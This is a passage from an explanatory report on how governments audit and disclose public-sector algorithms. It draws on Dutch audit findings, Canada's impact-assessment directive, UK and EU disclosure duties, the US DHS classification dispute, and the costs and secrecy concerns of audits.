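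Members of parliament sent the court further questions about the system, which it answered less than three weeks after the audit. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) reports that for about half of the profiles the auditors examined, the police hadn't explicitly justified why they needed the personal data. The police had also done nothing to reduce the risk of indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral criterion mainly affects one group.

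**The customs profiles** select shipments of military goods, and of civilian goods with military uses, for inspection. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek BHO* reports that customs can't show how effective the profiles are. Some of the profiles the auditors examined had one hit or none in 2024. Customs had set up another profile incorrectly. All but one of its hits resulted from that error, and the remaining hit led to nothing. Customs evaluated its profiles mainly by counting hits and inspections, not by looking at what inspectors found.

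The problem was that Customs hadn't linked each hit to its result, which it could have done in a spreadsheet. The software wasn't too complicated to understand, since these profiles are simple rules that don't learn from data. A benefits office that can't say how many of its flagged claims turned out to be wrong has the same problem, however advanced its model.

### Duties to assess and disclose

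Auditors and the public can examine a system only if they know it exists. Several governments therefore require public bodies to assess their systems, publish information about them, or both.

| Duty | Does it cover tools that advise an official? | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Yes | An impact assessment, and an expert review or its summary for systems with enough impact |
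| UK transparency records | Yes, if the tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public | A description of the tool and how staff use it |
| Dutch algorithm register | Yes | A description, the legal basis and which assessments exist |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Yes, if the system is high-risk | A summary in an EU database |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Only if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects | An entry in the agency's inventory |

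Canada has the strongest of these duties on paper. Its directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes cases where an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to answer a questionnaire before launching a system. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. The lowest is for brief effects that are easy to reverse, and the highest is for permanent ones. At the two highest levels, a person has to make the final decision. The department has to publish the questionnaire results before the system goes into use and update them when the system's functions or scope change.

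At the second level and above, independent experts must also review the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists academics, civil society researchers and officials from other parts of government as possible reviewers. It also allows outside vendors, so a department could choose a company that hopes to win a contract from it.

The UK requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool within the scope of its transparency standard. DWP's record for its advances model describes where the model fits into caseworkers' process, but the figures on how it treats different groups appeared in a separate fairness assessment. A record like this helps outsiders decide what further information to request.

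From December 2027, when the rules apply, public bodies that use the high-risk systems in Annex III must complete the EU's assessment before first using the system and send the results to the authority that enforces the AI Act. They will have to describe who could be harmed and how, what human oversight they have arranged, and what they will do if harm occurs. This could give an inspector a useful list of promises to check, but it won't show whether the body keeps them.

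Duties to register also need enforcing. Only 5% of the 433 Dutch AI systems were in the national register in 2024. The rules don't require every system to be there, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* points out, so this figure overstates the shortfall. But the Dutch cabinet acknowledged in August 2025 that progress was still insufficient, according to PrivacyWeb's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisicos Nederland* (2025). The number of entries can also mislead, since Customs has hundreds of profiles for military and related goods but presents them to the public as a single algorithm.

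### What one register entry shows

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested how much outsiders can learn from an entry in the algorithm register of a Dutch city, which they give the pseudonym De Gemeente. The register lists 18 algorithms in use and two retired ones. The researchers chose the entry for Avola, software that applies the written welfare rules to an applicant's data and advises a caseworker, who makes the decision. They interviewed four city employees. Two of these employees then helped to map how the system works and who controls it, together with two researchers from a municipal ombudsman and two staff members of campaign organisations.

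The entry shows which data Avola uses, which laws it applies, that a caseworker decides, and how to complain or request documents. It lists a fundamental rights assessment (FRAIA) and a privacy assessment (DPIA) only as "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes", without showing when the city carried them out, who took part or what they found. A participant from a campaign organisation pointed out that the entry emphasises the caseworker's role but can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers may be short of time, and quality-control staff check whether they had good reason to depart from Avola's recommendation.

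The city let the researchers read the FRAIA itself. They found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, but they did find that the city didn't track Avola's errors. Where the form required the city to list its measures of error, the city wrote that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. An outsider who reads "FRAIA: Yes" would probably assume that someone had checked how often the system was wrong.

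The study also found that complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case. If the city handles complaints one at a time and never compares them, it could correct a mistake for one person and leave the rule that caused it in place. The researchers consider this failure possible but didn't observe it. They worked with only eight participants and one entry, so they can't show how common gaps between an entry and the assessment behind it are. But the gap in this entry doesn't depend on the number of participants.

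Registers can improve an office's behaviour even if few citizens read them. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research that found this "disciplinary effect", which arises because an office has to find out what software it uses and what the risks are before it can fill in an entry. But Rotterdam's auditors concluded that it wasn't clear whom the city's register was meant to inform. An ombudsman's researcher in de Troya and colleagues' study said the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power", and that ombudsmen care more about what happened to the citizen.

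Most readers would find results more useful than a longer technical description. The benefits office's entry could read: "Last year the software flagged 5,000 of 100,000 claims. Investigators refused or reduced 1,000 of them. Of the 150 claimants who challenged the outcome, 60 won." From this, the cook could see that a challenge is worth making, and an auditor could see where to start.

### How classification can defeat an audit

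An office usually decides for itself whether its software falls under the strictest rules. Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, warned in 2024 that this gives organisations an incentive to classify a system as minimal risk to avoid meeting all the requirements. A supplier that uses an exemption under Article 6(3) of the AI Act has a similar incentive.

Even Canada's questionnaire can understate risk. A 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* told departments that didn't know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. A department that had never studied how long its mistakes affect people could therefore end up at a lower impact level than one that had. It would be safer to give an unknown risk the highest score until someone has investigated it.

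**The Homeland Security dispute.** The US dispute is about whether a human reviewer makes a tool lower-risk. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. Agencies must assess its effects, train staff, and let affected people appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive any safeguard. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety.

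*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion article by an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, objects to how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applies this definition. The memorandum presumes that certain kinds of AI are high-impact, but DHS excluded several such tools on the grounds that it doesn't fully rely on their output when it makes decisions or acts.

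One of them is a surveillance tower on the border. Its software detects people, vehicles and animals, estimates whether it has found a person, and alerts border agents. DHS reasons that the AI only signals that it has found something it was trained to recognise. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

DHS has a point about arrests, because an agent who reaches the place can see whether the software has mistaken a cow for a person, and any arrest should depend on what the agent finds. But sending the agent is also an action, and it can be serious for the person the agent finds there. The memorandum also refers to "a" principal basis, not the only one, so DHS needs to show more than that it doesn't rely entirely on the software.

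University admissions officers who saw different scores for similar applicants made almost the same decisions, so Froude's broader argument that people can't act independently of an AI output once they have seen it goes too far. How much a tool influences people has to be measured. DHS could support its classification by publishing how often agents ignore an alert and how often they find someone without an alert.

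UK employers seem to have made a similar mistake about their software. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the ICO's March 2026 report, many said that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools were making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on candidates.

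Those employers were therefore probably making solely automated decisions without all the safeguards the law requires. Participation was voluntary, so the participants may have been more careful than most. The summary doesn't say how many had the problem.

An auditor who starts from an office's list of high-risk systems will miss any that the office has misclassified. A better audit starts from purchase records and what officials have on their screens, then follows some cases to their outcomes. A system's classification should determine how thoroughly it is audited, but the auditor needs the power to examine any system that affects people, whatever the office calls it.

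### Costs, secrets and gaming

Audits take staff time that a small office may not have. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen describe one organisation where a small team was trying to finish more than fifty privacy assessments. More paperwork for every system could make such a backlog worse. About two-thirds of the 433 Dutch AI systems mainly support internal work and don't directly affect the public, so auditors could begin with the remaining systems, roughly 145 of them.

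Suppose an auditor reinvestigates 300 of the benefits office's 1,000 refusals and reductions from last year. At two hours each, this takes 600 hours, about a third of a full-time job. If 36 of the 300 turn out to be wrong, about 120 of the 1,000 probably are. If each of those 120 people lost €150 a week for six months, they lost about €470,000 in total.

For the claimants, the audit is clearly worth its cost, but the office being audited would have to pay for the auditor and then repay the money. Its managers therefore have little financial reason to commission one. Parliament should fund audits from a separate budget and let the audit office choose what to audit.

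When suppliers object that an audit could expose their trade secrets, the audit should still go ahead, with limits on who sees the code. The CJEU's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria already lets regulators and courts see such secrets, and contracts can give auditors access on similar terms. Most of what the public needs to know, such as how many refusals a tribunal overturned, isn't the supplier's secret.

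The risk of gaming is more serious. If the benefits office announced that it checks every claim with an income gap above €500, some people would hide €490 of income. The ICO accepts that employers have to balance giving candidates meaningful information about a tool's logic against the chance that they will use it to game the system. Dutch auditors likewise withheld the details of the customs profiles for security reasons.

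But those auditors still told parliament that a profile was set up wrongly, that some profiles had almost no hits, and that customs hadn't evaluated the profiles properly. These findings would not help a smuggler much. An office can similarly keep its exact threshold confidential but still publish its error rates, its overturned refusals and the share of each group that it flags.

Secrecy has also protected bad systems. Journalists were able to show how Amsterdam's Smart Check had failed because the city gave them access to the model, whereas DWP did not at first publish its findings of bias. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority criticised an algorithm used to detect student grant fraud as discriminatory and unsubstantiated, and found that the benefits agency UWV had illegally used algorithms to detect unemployment fraud, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory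 algorithms to collect data* (2024). The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, called these cases "most likely just the tip of the iceberg". The harm from publishing results, as opposed to detection rules, looks small compared with the harm in these examples.

Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. The Dutch audit of nine algorithms led the responsible minister to promise improvements. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen also report that organisations took privacy more seriously after audits, though both researchers are judging their own employer's work. But *Algorithmic audit*, a paper from the DRCF, a group of UK regulators, reports that too little sometimes happens after an audit, particularly because the people affected have no way to get redress.

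In the audit report, the auditor should therefore set a date for a second visit and state what the office owes people it has already harmed. If the auditor finds 36 wrong outcomes in a sample of 300, the office should reopen the other 700 cases. At the same error rate, about 84 of the people in those cases have probably lost money too, and most of them won't know they have reason to complain.
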